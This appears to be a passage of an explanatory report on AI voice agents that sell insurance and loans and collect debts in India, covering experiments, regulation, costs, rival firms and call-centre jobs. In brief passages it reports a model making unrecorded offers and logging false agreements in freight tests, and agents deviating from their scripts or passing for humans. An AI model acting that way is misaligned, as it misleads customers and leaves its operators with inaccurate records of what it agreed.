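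In the transcripts, 5% of the agent's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical failures. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, cautions that the evidence covers one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the experiment. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he said that current voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

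The AI sales agent that Tannenbaum tested in text chat sold as well as human staff. The 59 employees were reasonably experienced, with a median of 25 months in their jobs, and kept their usual scripts and incentives. But in both experiments, the people talking to the AI had more reason to cooperate than late borrowers do.

### What should carry over to selling insurance and loans

A debt collector asks for money that the borrower already owes, so guilt can help the caller. A customer who turns down a health policy has little to feel guilty about, so a machine's inability to make people feel ashamed should matter less in sales than in debt collection. The 2019 loan-renewal experiment is consistent with this, because its chatbot matched proficient workers when customers weren't told it was a chatbot. But telling them cut its sales sharply, so the kind of task cannot explain the whole difference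 between AI and human callers.

Weaker promises to AI callers are likely to matter in sales too. A customer may agree to a policy on the phone but still need to pay the premium or send medical records. If she feels less bound by what she told a machine, an AI agent could win as many verbal agreements as a person but complete fewer sales. Premiums received and loans paid out are therefore better measures of an AI agent's performance than verbal agreements.

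AI callers should do better when customers need only a reminder. On small debts, the long-run gap shrank to about 2 points for borrowers with good credit scores but remained larger for those with poor scores. Choi and colleagues think borrowers with good scores mainly needed reminding, while those with poor scores needed persuading. Many insurance renewals also depend mainly on a reminder, so Arrowhead's reported success with renewals is easier to believe than an equally large gain in selling new policies would be.

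The quick recovery after people took over is less likely to happen in sales. A late borrower still owes the money on day 6, so a human caller gets another chance to collect it. A customer who hangs up on an AI agent may buy from a competitor or block the number. An insurer that plans to use AI for the first call and people for the second should therefore test that sequence against using people for both calls.

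Lasting harm from AI sales calls is harder to predict. Customers may resent an offer less than a demand for money, but if borrowers feel less obliged to a company that deals with them through machines, some may repay less reliably. Neither the sales experiments nor Arrowhead's published results track borrowers long enough to show whether this happens. A lender could test it by randomly assigning sales calls to AI or human callers and comparing the two groups' repayments over the following year.

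## The rules for an automated sales call in India

If a bank uses a voice agent to sell an insurer's health policy to the woman in Nagpur whose father has diabetes, three regulators' rules apply to the call. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) controls how companies may phone people. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) supervises how banks and non-bank lenders sell. The Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India (IRDAI) supervises insurers and the firms that distribute their policies. If the insurer made the call itself, only the telecom and insurance rules would apply.

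Several of the strictest rules have not started yet.

| Rules | What they cover | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TRAI's rules on commercial calls, as amended in 2025 | Permission, phone numbers, notice of automated dialling | In force |
| TRAI's amendment of 18 September 2026 | Calls made by software, faster action on spam | Final, probably in force since October |
| IRDAI's policyholder protection rules of 2024 | Time to cancel a new policy | In force |
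| Reserve Bank's outsourcing rules | Responsibility for suppliers | In force |
| Reserve Bank's selling rules of June 2026 | Consent, suitability, refunds | Final, start on 1 January 2027 |
| Reserve Bank's debt-collection rules of August 2026 | Recording, calling hours, harassment | Final, start on 1 January 2027 |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act and its rules | Use of personal data | Main duties due in May 2027 |
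| Synthetic media rules of February 2026 | Labels on AI-generated audio and video | In force |

TRAI's draft of the September amendment set a start date 30 days after publication. If the final version kept that delay, the amendment took effect in October.

### Permission to call

Under TRAI's *Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference (Second Amendment) Regulations, 2025*, a company in India may phone someone with an advertisement unless she has blocked that type of call in an official register. Even then, it may call if she has given explicit digital consent. The company must also register with a telecom operator, because any commercial call from an unregistered company counts as spam.

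A customer who asks about a product also gives permission, but it lasts only seven days under the September amendment, according to Prokerala's *TRAI tightens spam rules, mandates pre-declaration for robocalls* (2026). A bank cannot treat last month's requests for insurance quotes as permission to call.

From 1 January, RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Responsible Business Conduct) Second Amendment Directions* (2026) will allow banks to send promotional communication only to customers who have explicitly agreed to receive it. Banks will also need explicit consent before a product is "offered / sold". In *From Consent to Compensation*, the lawyers Agarwal, Bhattacharjee and Ghosh (2026) take "offered" to mean that a bank needs consent even to approach an existing customer. They also think a bank needs separate consent for each product, so a customer who agreed to hear about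 loans has not agreed to hear about health insurance.

That reading depends heavily on one word, and most of the methods of consent the Reserve Bank lists suit a purchase better than a first contact. But the separate rule on promotional communication supports the same conclusion, so a cautious bank will call only people who have agreed to receive such communication.

This could remove much of the benefit of calling more people. In the earlier example based on Paytm's figures, agents called 15,000 customers and sold to 435. If only a fifth of those customers had agreed to receive insurance offers, the agents could call 3,000 and would make 87 sales at the same conversion rate. The rate would probably be higher, since people who agree to hear offers are more likely to want them, but it would have to be five times as high to produce 435 sales.

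### The number and the dialling software

The bank cannot make the sales call from an ordinary ten-digit number. Promotional calls come from numbers beginning with 140, and financial firms' service and transactional calls come from numbers beginning with 1600, according to TRAI (2025). A further TRAI direction (2025) gave insurance firms until 15 February 2026 to move these service and transactional calls to 1600 numbers. IRDAI passed the instruction on to insurers and intermediaries in a circular, reproduced in TaxGuru's *Implementation of TRAI Direction on mandatory adoption of 1600-series*.

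A service call can easily become a promotional one. A reminder that a policy is about to expire can be a service call, but if the agent then suggests a larger policy, the whole call becomes promotional under TRAI's rules, and the bank has made it from the wrong number. A human caller can make the same mistake, but a language model trained to sell may make it on thousands of renewal calls. The bank can prevent this by barring the agent from discussing other products on calls from 1600-series numbers.

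Since 2025, a company has had to tell its telecom operator in advance and in writing that it uses automated dialling and why. *Trai Targets Spam Calls From Apps* (Aulakh, 2026) reported that the September amendment extended this rule to calls that software starts without a person dialling, including those with artificial voices. Arrowhead's outbound calls fit that description. The company must declare the numbers it uses, and operators treat undeclared calls as spam and may charge up to 5 paise for them.

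At that rate, 15,000 undeclared calls would cost at most 750 rupees, or about $8. That is trivial for a company making long sales calls, and calls from 140 and 1600 numbers are exempt anyway. Losing its phone lines would hurt the company much more. An operator can now investigate a caller after three complaints, down from five, if its spam-detection software has also flagged the caller. For an agent that calls 15,000 people, three complaints amount to one per 5,000 people. Operators must also act on some flagged callers when nobody has complained, Kumar reports in *Trai Orders Telecom Firms To Act Against AI-Flagged Spammers Without Consumer Complaints*.

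Truecaller and similar apps may not automatically label calls from the official numbers as spam, Aulakh reported. Customers can still recognise a 140 number and decide not to answer.

### What the agent must tell the customer

From January, the Reserve Bank will require a bank's employees and outside sellers to disclose charges at the start of a call and explain the terms to anyone who plans to buy. They must not mislead or pressure customers, or promise anything the bank has not authorised. The bank must also make clear that the health policy comes from another company. Sales calls should normally take place between 9 a.m. and 7 p.m., so an AI agent's ability to work all night gives it little advantage in selling.

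Besides describing a product accurately, the bank must check that it suits the customer's age, income, financial knowledge and tolerance for risk, unless the bank has classed it as suitable for everyone. Selling an unsuitable product is mis-selling even if the customer explicitly agreed to buy it. The agent therefore has to ask questions before it recommends anything, and the bank has to decide which answers should end the sale.

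The same rules ban "dark patterns", designs that trick people into choices they did not intend to make. Most of the Reserve Bank's examples concern screens, such as a false countdown timer. But its definition of shaming a customer into buying includes audio, so it could cover a voice agent that asks a customer whether she really wants to leave her father unprotected. Banks must test and periodically audit their user interfaces for dark patterns. For a voice agent, that would mean testing conversations as well as reading the script.

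Some requirements assume a human seller. A bank must ensure that its employees, and the individuals who sell for its outside agencies, hold any qualification the relevant regulator demands. Software cannot take a qualifying exam, and the rule's wording does not cover it because it is neither an employee nor an individual. The bank may therefore need no certificate for an AI agent, or a qualified person may have to complete the sale. A bank would be wise to ask the regulator before assuming that no certificate is needed.

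### Does the agent have to say it is a machine?

No Indian rule in force appears to require a voice agent to tell the customer that it is a machine. Prokerala reported that automated calls must carry a "pre-declaration". According to Aulakh's fuller account, companies make this declaration to their telecom operators rather than to customers.

Lying to a customer is riskier than not volunteering that the caller is an AI. If she asks whether she is talking to a person and the agent says yes, the bank may break the Reserve Bank's ban on misleading customers, which takes effect in January. India's consumer protection law already prohibits deceptive sales practices. An agent should therefore say it is an AI when asked, even if it does not volunteer this.

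India's synthetic media rules probably do not cover automated sales calls. The rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require labels on realistic AI-generated audio and video, including a spoken notice at the start of audio. The duty falls on intermediaries, such as social media platforms and services that let people create or share this material, so a bank does not take it on merely by phoning a customer. The duty could arguably extend to calls, because Indian law counts telecom operators as intermediaries and Arrowhead's synthetic voices are meant to pass for human ones. But the rules also require permanent identifying data where feasible, which suits a file or a post much better than a live conversation.

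TRAI's list of publications (2026) includes draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecom networks and services, issued for comment on 30 October. These are only a draft, so they create no duty to disclose either.

The European Union, by contrast, has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. Under its AI Act, providers must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That exception is very unlikely to cover an agent that customers mistake for a person for 20 minutes. The duty falls on the company that supplies the system, so if Arrowhead sold in the EU, it could not let its clients decide whether to disclose.

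US federal rules focus on consent. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI voices are "artificial" voices under a 1991 law on phone calls, so companies generally need a customer's written consent before using one in a sales call. The caller must identify the company responsible for the call. Later in 2024, the commission proposed that callers also disclose their use of AI.

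In India, then, the decision rests largely with the company making the call, which may lose sales if it discloses.

### Recording the call and agreeing to buy

The Reserve Bank's selling rules require a bank to be able to document the customer's consent, but not to record the whole sales call. A "digitally recorded confirmation" is one of the accepted methods, so a recording of the customer agreeing could count. IRDAI's 2011 guidelines on selling insurance remotely went further and required standard scripts and recorded calls. IRDAI consolidated its rules in 2024, and it is unclear how much of the detail in the 2011 guidelines still binds insurers.

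Consent must be "specific, informed and unambiguous". An "ok" said while the agent is talking, like the one that led to a false agreement in the freight tests, would not meet that standard. The bank must also point out the price, risks and exit terms to the customer before she agrees, using the regulator's standard document where one exists, such as the information sheet IRDAI prescribes for health policies. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the bank must provide such documents when it asks for consent.

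If a customer consents through a user interface, the bank must set the default answer to no and prevent her from accepting without going through the terms. An agent can explain the main points of a 20-page policy but cannot sensibly read it all out. The practical solution is to send the documents to her phone and ask her to confirm with a one-time password after reading them.

### Use of the customer's data

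The Digital Personal Data Protection Act became law in 2023, but rules published in November 2025 delay its main duties by 18 months, to May 2027. Until then, older rules require companies to get consent before collecting sensitive information such as medical history and financial details.

Under the new Act, consent must be specific and customers must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that in a dispute, the bank has to prove that it gave proper notice and obtained consent. The bank also remains responsible for data that a supplier processes on its behalf. In this call, the customer describes her father's diabetes as well as her own circumstances, and her consent does not automatically cover his medical information.

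Training a model on the recordings is harder to justify than using them to complete the sale. Arrowhead builds agents from clients' past calls, and the people on those calls may have agreed to be recorded only for quality checks. If Arrowhead used the recordings to improve a model it sells to other clients, it would be using them for its own purposes and could become directly responsible under the Act. If someone withdraws consent, Arrowhead can delete the recording but cannot easily remove what a model has learned from it.

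### Complaints and refunds

A customer who did not want the call has seven days to make a formal spam complaint to her telecom operator. She can complain about a registered company, such as a registered bank, only if she had already recorded her preferences in the official register. The September amendment also introduced an appeal process for consumers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *TRAI Tightens Anti-Spam Rules, Brings AI-based Detection, Automated Calls Under Framework* (2026).

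Complaints cover only a small part of the spam problem. *TRAI cracks down on spam calls* (Mehta, 2026) reported 1.53 million complaints and 19.9 billion suspected spam communications flagged by AI, or about 13,000 flags per complaint. The flags include messages as well as calls, and some will be mistakes. The authorities had acted against more than 124,000 phone lines and other telecom resources and blacklisted 374 entities.

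If the customer bought the policy and the agent misled her, she can complain to the bank. From January, a bank that finds mis-selling must refund everything she paid and compensate her for any loss under the bank's own rules. She must complain within the time the insurance regulator, IRDAI, allows, or within 30 days of receiving the signed terms if IRDAI sets no limit. IRDAI also gives buyers of most health policies 30 days to cancel without proving that anyone misled them.

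Thirty days gives a buyer time to read the policy and find a mistake, but it doesn't help if she discovers an exclusion only when she makes a claim. The Reserve Bank will also require banks to ask customers for feedback within 30 days of a sale, to check that they understood the product and its risks. Banks may do this with a random sample, so many buyers won't be contacted.

### Selling a loan and collecting a debt

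The Reserve Bank is the main regulator for loans, whether the seller is a bank or a non-bank lender. It has issued parallel selling rules for both, with the same start date (RBI, 2026). The customer must receive a standard statement of the loan's cost, and existing rules on digital lending give her at least a day to cancel the loan. If she cancels, she must repay the money with the interest due for that time.

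Lenders may also be tempted to sell insurance on loan calls. From January, a lender may not require a borrower to buy another company's product to get a loan, unless the product protects against a risk on the loan. In that case, the borrower can choose the provider. The lender also may not add the premium to the loan without the borrower's explicit consent. An agent selling both products therefore needs separate answers from the borrower on the loan and the insurance.

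Debt-collection calls have stricter rules. RBI's *Third Amendment Directions* (2026) require non-bank lenders to record calls with borrowers in default, keep the recordings for six months and log the time and number of calls. Callers may phone only between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m. unless the borrower agrees to another time. They must not call excessively or anonymously, or mislead borrowers about what they owe or what will happen if they do not pay. A voice agent that quotes the wrong late fee could break that last rule, so Kissht has a legal reason to stop its planned repayment agent from calculating amounts.

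Callers may discuss the debt only with the borrower or a guarantor. In the Chinese experiment by Choi and colleagues, human callers gained part of their advantage by phoning borrowers' parents and coworkers. Indian lenders that obey the new rules cannot do this, so the gap between human and AI callers may be somewhat smaller in India.

The rules also require callers to avoid calling during family bereavements, medical emergencies and weddings. A person who hears crying or wedding music may realise she should hang up, but a voice agent that converts speech to text could miss the situation unless its designers have given it a way to detect such sounds or the borrower explains.

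### Who answers for a false statement

If the agent tells the customer that the policy covers her father's diabetes from the first day, when it has a waiting period, her claim is primarily against the bank. From January, the bank must refund her if it establishes mis-selling. The Reserve Bank described its rules as "channel-agnostic" and said they place overall responsibility on the regulated company, according to Outlook Business' *RBI issued stricter norms to curb mis-selling of financial products and services*. The Reserve Bank's existing outsourcing rules also leave a bank responsible for work it gives to suppliers.

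The bank could not easily argue that the software acted on its own. India's Information Technology Act treats an electronic record, which can include sound, as coming from a company if a system programmed on the company's behalf sent it automatically. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's similar argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. That decision does not bind Indian courts, but they would find its reasoning hard to reject.

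If the insurer had made the call itself, it would answer to the customer and IRDAI. If a licensed distributor such as Turtlemint had made it, IRDAI could act against the distributor and might also hold the insurer responsible. In either case, the customer would not need to find out who wrote the software.

Arrowhead's own liability depends mainly on its contracts. A bank that supplied the wrong waiting period would have little basis for recovering its losses from Arrowhead, but it would have a much better claim if the agent ignored a correct script. Who pays could therefore depend on whether the logs discussed earlier trace the error to the bank's script or to the agent.

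Arrowhead might also count as one of the bank's direct selling agents. The Reserve Bank defines these as any outside company or individual that a bank engages to sell to, market to or influence customers, whatever the contract calls them. A supplier that runs the sales calls fits that definition better than one that licenses software for the bank's staff to operate. A bank would have to name such an agent on its website and get the agent's promise to follow a code of conduct.

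Refunds and compensation could be a significant expense for a small supplier. If the agent had misled all 435 buyers in the Paytm-style example and each had paid 15,000 rupees, refunds would total about 6.5 million rupees ($72,500), or 2.4% of Arrowhead's seed round. Compensation for a few large hospital bills could add much more.

### Would software reduce mis-selling?

Gupta argues that large human sales teams lead to mis-selling. She has a point about individual callers, because someone who needs one more sale to earn a bonus may skip an exclusion or exaggerate a benefit, and a tired beginner may forget to mention the exclusion. A voice agent earns no bonus and can read the same warning on every call.

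But the people who choose the automated caller's script still have sales targets, as would a supplier paid per sale. A company that tests many scripts and keeps whichever sells most may end up with misleading wording that nobody deliberately wrote. Even an accurate script can persuade someone to buy an unsuitable policy, such as one she cannot afford.

Consistency also changes how mistakes spread. Suppose a bank splits 15,000 calls equally among 100 human callers, and five of them wrongly promise immediate cover for diabetes. Then 750 customers hear the false promise. If an AI agent's script contains the same mistake, all 15,000 hear it. If the bank has a 5% chance of approving such a script, the average number of misled customers is still 750, but the actual number is either zero or 15,000.

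A mistake in the script is easier to find and correct. A reviewer who knows the policy will hear it in the first recording, but would need to sample 59 of the human calls for a 95% chance of hearing one false promise. The bank can then correct the agent once for all later calls, instead of having to identify and retrain the five callers.

This advantage depends on the agent following its script, which language models do not always do. In the freight tests, for example, GPT-Live made unrecorded offers. Other mistakes may appear only when a customer asks an unusual question. If such a mistake occurs in one call in 1,000, a reviewer would need to sample about 3,000 calls for the same 95% chance of finding one. Software can search every transcript, but it has to recognise the false answer.

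Voice agents should therefore reduce mis-selling caused by individual callers' carelessness or bonuses, as long as code checks the important facts. They will not stop a company that wants to sell unsuitable policies, and they will let it reach more people. Banks must collect customer feedback from January, and they could use it to test Gupta's argument by comparing how well people understand policies bought from voice agents and from human callers.

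## The market, the rival companies and the human callers

Vardhan Dharnidharka, who led Stellaris's investment in Arrowhead, values the Indian market for voice AI in finance at $3 billion. He says in MergerLinks' *Stellaris Venture Partners led a $3m seed round in Arrowhead* that less than $50 million of this, or under 2%, is "penetrated so far". Stellaris benefits if people believe Arrowhead has room to grow, and it has not published a method for the estimate. Market size matters a lot to a venture fund because even 1% of $3 billion a year would give a supplier $30 million in revenue.

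The $3 billion figure must describe what financial firms could spend one day. Nolan (2025), in *Voice AI startup Giga raises $61 million to take on customer service*, cited an estimate of $3.14 billion for the whole voice AI market in 2024, so Indian finance alone cannot have been spending nearly as much. The $50 million figure is more plausible. Haptik, an Indian company that sells AI agents for customer service, has reached annual revenue of $18 million, according to The Tatva, and few Indian suppliers are likely to be much larger.

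### Checking the $3 billion

At an illustrative price of $0.05 a minute, $3 billion would pay for 60 billion minutes of calls a year, or about an hour for each of India's roughly one billion adults. *Does Voicebots Make Business Sense?*, by astTECS, a voicebot seller, puts the going rate in India at 2 to 7 rupees a minute. At January's exchange rate of about 90 rupees to the dollar, $3 billion is 270 billion rupees, which would pay for 39 billion minutes at the highest price and 135 billion at the lowest.

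Indian companies probably don't hold 60 billion minutes of financial conversation a year now. Exotel's *Demand from enterprises keeps telcos’ voice channel revenue growing*, an undated Economic Times article, gives an industry estimate of 3 to 4 billion business calls a month across all sectors. It also quotes the founder of a communications start-up, who said that people answer hardly 25 of every 100 telemarketing calls. If they answered all business calls at that rate, they would answer 9 to 12 billion a year. Those calls would all have to be about money and last five to seven minutes on average to reach 60 billion minutes.

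That check is rough, because call volumes have probably grown since the article appeared and people answer a delivery driver more readily than a telemarketer. Cheaper calls alone won't fill the gap if customers refuse to pick up. In a survey by the research agency Kantar for Truecaller, 79% of Indians avoided business calls from unknown numbers (Business Today, *79% of Indians avoid unknown business calls, creating new challenge for brands*, 2026). Truecaller sells caller identification and so benefits from that finding, though it fits the start-up founder's estimate.

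Dharnidharka may instead have counted what financial firms spend on human callers. *AI Voice Agent vs Hiring Telecallers*, published by VoiceGenie, another seller of voice agents, puts the cost of a caller at 28,000 rupees a month, including salary, office and management. At that rate, $3 billion would cover the cost of about 800,000 callers for a year. Indian finance might employ that many, counting branch staff and outside agencies that sell loans by phone. But a market measured this way shrinks as cheaper software replaces people. If voice agents did all the work at half the cost, their suppliers would earn $1.5 billion a year.

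The estimate is therefore best read as a generous upper limit. It still suggests that there are enough potential customers for a company as small as Arrowhead. How much they will pay is less certain, because human callers in India are cheap to hire.

### What a minute of conversation costs

Voice agents compete with expensive employees in the United States and Europe, but human callers cost less in India. The voicebot supplier astTECS estimates that a human caller there costs about 4 rupees a minute, in the middle of the range it gives for voicebots. It concludes that the market is "not yet at the tipping point" where voicebots are clearly cheaper. Its comparison deserves more weight than most suppliers' because a company that sells voicebots has no reason to understate the saving.

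OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live, which is also more than 4 rupees, even before the charge for the separate text model. An Indian supplier that pays for models in dollars faces higher costs when the rupee falls. By July 2026 a dollar cost 95.65 rupees, according to a Reuters item in Zerodha's *TeamLease Services*, so the same minute cost about 6% more in rupees than in January, while callers' salaries had not changed with the exchange rate.

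VoiceGenie reports a far larger saving than astTECS. It compares 12.7 rupees for a human call with 0.70 to 1.80 rupees for one by its own agent. The two companies can both be right, because the cost of a human minute depends on how much of the day the caller spends talking:

cost per minute = monthly cost ÷ (working days × minutes of conversation a day)

VoiceGenie assumes 100 calls a day and 22 working days a month. Its agent's calls last 25 to 40 seconds, so a person making 100 calls of that length would talk for about an hour a day at most. The table applies the formula to a caller who costs 28,000 rupees a month. That caller would have to talk for more than five hours a day to bring the cost down to 4 rupees a minute.

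| Conversation per day | Human cost per minute | Agent at 2 rupees a minute | Agent at 7 rupees a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 21.2 rupees | 91% cheaper | 67% cheaper |
| 2 hours | 10.6 rupees | 81% cheaper | 34% cheaper |
| 3 hours | 7.1 rupees | 72% cheaper | 1% cheaper |
| 4 hours | 5.3 rupees | 62% cheaper | 32% dearer |
| 5 hours 18 minutes | 4.0 rupees | 50% cheaper | 75% dearer |

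Voice agents save the most labour on short calls that few people answer, such as payment reminders, because a human making these calls spends much of the day dialling and waiting. Someone selling health insurance in 20-minute conversations needs only 12 of them to fill four hours. Arrowhead specialises in these long calls, where the labour saving is likely to be smallest.

India's low wages narrow the saving further. An agent at 4.5 rupees a minute is 15% cheaper than a person at 5.3 rupees, but it would be 89% cheaper in a country where a person cost 40 rupees. Arrowhead, which has not published its prices, has good reason to advertise its conversion rate more than its price. If its agents really sell to 45% more of the customers they call, in calls of the same length, a client that pays human callers 4 rupees a minute could pay Arrowhead up to 5.8 rupees without spending more per sale.

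Buyers comparing AI with human callers can easily underestimate the cost of either. VoxTurn, which sells voice agents, argued in a press release carried by The Tribune that firms compare a supplier's price per minute with a human caller's salary and forget the caller's other costs. Acefone, a phone-system company, warns that suppliers' headline prices can leave out set-up, subscriptions, phone charges, connections to the client's software, support, and limits on simultaneous calls.

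### What Indian companies reported in October 2026

The survey by the software trade body Nasscom and Krisp suggests that many companies save money with voice AI. Business Standard's *Voice AI adoption scales up in India, moves beyond experimentation* (2026) reports that 61% of respondents said it had cut the cost of an "eligible interaction" by more than 20%. "Eligible" presumably means that the software can handle the interaction. If 40% of a company's calls were eligible, a 20% saving on those would reduce its total call costs by 8%.

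The percentages are hard to interpret because neither Business Standard nor IANS reported how many organisations took part or how Nasscom and Krisp chose them. Only 44% had voice AI in production (31% in limited production and 13% at scale). The 61% figure for savings must therefore either exclude organisations that have not used voice AI or include savings seen only in trials. Savings in trials may not last, since the supplier's engineers often help to run them.

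Among organisations using voice AI at scale, 30% also reported higher revenue, or about 4% of everyone surveyed. Some of the others may use it only for support, which isn't meant to raise revenue, but the result still suggests that cost savings are much more common than the sales gains Arrowhead promises.

Krisp has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells call centres software that removes background noise, changes accents and translates speech. Its chief executive told Business Standard that the company expects India to become its largest market by deployment within a few years (*India set to become Krisp's largest voice AI deployment market*, 2026). The survey counts software of this kind as "voice AI", along with automated quality checks, speech analysis and tools that assist human staff, IANS reported. Not all of the 13% of companies using voice AI at scale have therefore handed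 their calls to voice agents.

### Rivals for the same clients

Arrowhead raised the same amount as Karta AI, a Bengaluru start-up that Vardhan described in October 2026, and about a twentieth of what Giga raised.

| | Arrowhead | Karta AI | Giga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reported round | $3 million seed | $3 million seed | $61 million Series A |
| Lead investors | Stellaris | PeerCapital and Cedar Hill Capital | Redpoint Ventures |
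| Main work | Selling by phone for financial firms | Answering calls to banks, lenders and insurers | Customer support for large companies |
| A known customer | Paytm | An unnamed home-loan company | DoorDash, a food delivery company |
| Claimed result | 45% higher conversion at one client | About 70% of queries resolved, at half the cost, at one client | Set-up in under two weeks |

Two other Indian voice AI companies, Smallest.ai and Desible.ai, have reportedly raised $8 million and 320 million rupees (about $3.5 million), respectively. These amounts indicate how long each company can afford to lose money, but they are little help in judging whose agents sell best.

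Karta became a direct competitor when Arrowhead, whose agents had only made outgoing calls, began answering calls at Kissht. The two now offer lenders much the same service. Karta reports about two million conversations a month in more than 25 languages, and Arrowhead has not published a comparable volume.

Giga's product handles customer support rather than sales, but the company describes it in terms very similar to Arrowhead's. A client uploads transcripts and policies, and Giga's own orchestration layer listens, checks databases and replies in less than half a second, Nolan reported. Giga already has several financial clients, and its agents do tasks for them such as contacting customers about unusual transfers. Giga can run its whole system on a client's own cloud with open-source models, so it never sees the client's data. Arrowhead also offers to run its system on a client's premises,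 so privacy gives it no clear advantage over Giga.

Larger suppliers have a different strength, because they already provide the phone line or the computers. Tata Communications sells banks and insurers a voice AI platform with ready-made templates, hosted on its own cloud, according to Tech Edition's *Tata Communications introduces voice AI platform to reshape banking and fintech engagement*. Exotel, which routes business calls and counts ICICI Bank among its clients, also sells AI agents. Shaikh's *Meet the Companies Giving Voice to AI Bots* (2025) describes how the sports retailer Decathlon used Exotel's phone network with an agent from another company, Yellow.ai. The share of calls that Decathlon settled without staff rose from about 25% with its old phone menu to nearly 55 to 60%.

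A bank on one supplier's client list may also use other suppliers. Gnani.ai, an Indian voice AI company, lists Axis Bank, Muthoot Finance and Bank of Baroda as customers, and Arrowhead lists Bank of Baroda's credit card business.

### Can a small specialist last?

Clients may stay with Arrowhead because leaving is inconvenient. Its agents have to read customer records, update applications and send payment links, and the client's staff get used to its controls. Activant Capital, a technology investor, describes barriers to switching as "less contractual than technical and operational". It estimates that switching takes eight to twelve months, and that compliance checks can add two to four more in regulated industries such as health care.

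Arrowhead and Giga both promise a working agent in less than two weeks. If that is all the time a new client needs, an existing client can switch to a rival just as quickly. Exotel estimates two to four months for a large company that wants several languages and a connection to its customer database. The two-week figure probably covers a first agent for one type of call, and switching gets harder as the client connects more of its systems. Arrowhead is therefore much less likely to lose a client that uses it for sales, renewals and support than one running a single campaign.

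Recordings of sales calls may give Arrowhead another advantage. Arrowhead can learn from them which explanations of a waiting period confuse people, while a company that has never sold insurance by phone would have to find out for itself. But the client owns or controls most of those recordings and can give them to Arrowhead's replacement. India's data law may also stop Arrowhead from using one client's calls to improve the agents it sells to another.

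Compliance work is easier to reuse, because a supplier that has built tests for one bank can offer them to the next. From January, banks will need to test their sales conversations for dark patterns and document customers' consent. This could help Arrowhead compete with a general support company such as Giga, but it will help less against Gnani.ai, which advertises that voice AI "solves compliance and cost simultaneously".

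Cheaper general models reduce Arrowhead's costs, but they also reduce its rivals' costs, so competition would pass most of the saving on to clients. They also weaken the case for Arrowhead's own small model, which has to stay cheaper or faster than models that much richer companies keep improving. The parts of its product that general models don't supply, such as checks on spoken prices and connections to an insurer's records, should hold their value longer.

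Some clients could build their own agents. Bolna, an Indian start-up, sells a platform on which companies create voice agents from their own transcripts and route calls to cheaper or better models as needed, according to Y Combinator's *Bolna AI*. Whether building an agent is worthwhile depends on call volume. At 4.5 rupees a minute, a lender that buys one million minutes a year spends 4.5 million rupees, hardly enough to employ two senior engineers at the salary Arrowhead once advertised. With 50 million minutes, the bill rises to 225 million rupees ($2.5 million), which could pay for a whole team.

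For now, most companies seem to want outside help with voice AI. In the Nasscom and Krisp survey, 41% combined their own teams with outside suppliers and another 29% developed it jointly with partners. These arrangements teach the client's engineers how the system works, so the client may need its supplier less in three years.

Arrowhead's best chance is to prove that its agents sell more than other companies' agents. Integrations and compliance work can delay a client's departure, but a bank can test two suppliers on random halves of the same customer list and move its calls to the winner. If Arrowhead kept winning such tests, it could charge more than a general supplier even as the technology became cheaper. Otherwise, it would be competing on price against companies with far more money. A larger company might also buy it, as the conglomerate Reliance bought Haptik in 2019.

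### The people who make the calls now

Outlook Business reported that Microsoft, Uber, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Hyatt have cut customer-support jobs as they adopt AI, and that analysts expect growing pressure on India and the Philippines. That pressure was not yet obvious in August 2026, when *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) described overseas call-centre employment as still rising steeply. Some companies may be cutting expensive jobs at home while others add cheaper ones abroad.

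Hiring in India's call centres and back offices slowed sharply before voice agents were common. Call centres, payroll offices and data-handling firms employ 1.65 million people, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence chatbots replacing India’s call-centre workers* (2025), citing figures from the staffing firm TeamLease Digital. The industry added 177,000 workers in the year to 2022 and 130,000 the next year, but fewer than 17,000 in each of the following two years. Growth of about 1% a year leaves few openings for young people looking for a first office job. TeamLease Digital's chief executive blamed automation and digitalisation. The end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

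These figures don't separate telephone sales from the rest, and they may miss callers whom banks and small loan agencies employ directly. At 2 to 7 rupees a minute, the $50 million market estimate for finance equals roughly 640 million to 2.25 billion minutes of calls a year. A person who talks for 5 hours 18 minutes a day covers about 84,000 minutes a year, so the agents would do the work of roughly 8,000 to 27,000 human callers. The number would be higher if callers talked less. But many of the agents' calls don't replace anyone's work. Arrowhead's renewals client, for example, had never had enough staff to call everyone.

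Individual companies have made deep job cuts. The Media Ant, a Bengaluru advertising agency, replaced its six-person call centre with a voice bot named Neha, The Tatva reported. LimeChat, which makes customer-service chatbots, says it has automated around 5,000 Indian jobs, and that a client paying it 100,000 rupees a month replaces at least 15 workers. That is less than 6,700 rupees a month per worker, about a quarter of VoiceGenie's figure for a telephone caller. Most of LimeChat's work is text chat, which is cheaper to automate than calls, and the company benefits from a high estimate.

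Ramani Dathi, the chief financial officer of TeamLease Services, told Misra of Reuters in May 2026 that firms which halved their staff after adopting AI were returning within months because they needed people to manage the tools. She advised clients to keep 20% to 30% of their workers on outsourced or other flexible terms. Her company supplies such workers, so it stands to benefit from this advice. People who return on temporary contracts may have less job security than before.

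Krisp's executives expect AI to bring call-centre jobs to India. Software that translates speech or changes an accent would let someone in a small Indian city serve customers in America, and Indian callers could then take work from callers in the Philippines. That may help people who answer support calls for foreign companies, but it offers little to someone who sells Indian insurance in Tamil, since her customers already understand her.

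She is the worker Arrowhead's agents compete with most directly. Experienced callers may keep the difficult conversations, as staff at Kissht do when a customer mentions the Reserve Bank. Beginners are more exposed because they usually learn on the simpler calls, which companies automate first. At the health-insurance client where Arrowhead's agents have completely replaced manual calling, even experienced callers have lost that work. Arrowhead has not disclosed how many callers were replaced or whether the client gave them other jobs.
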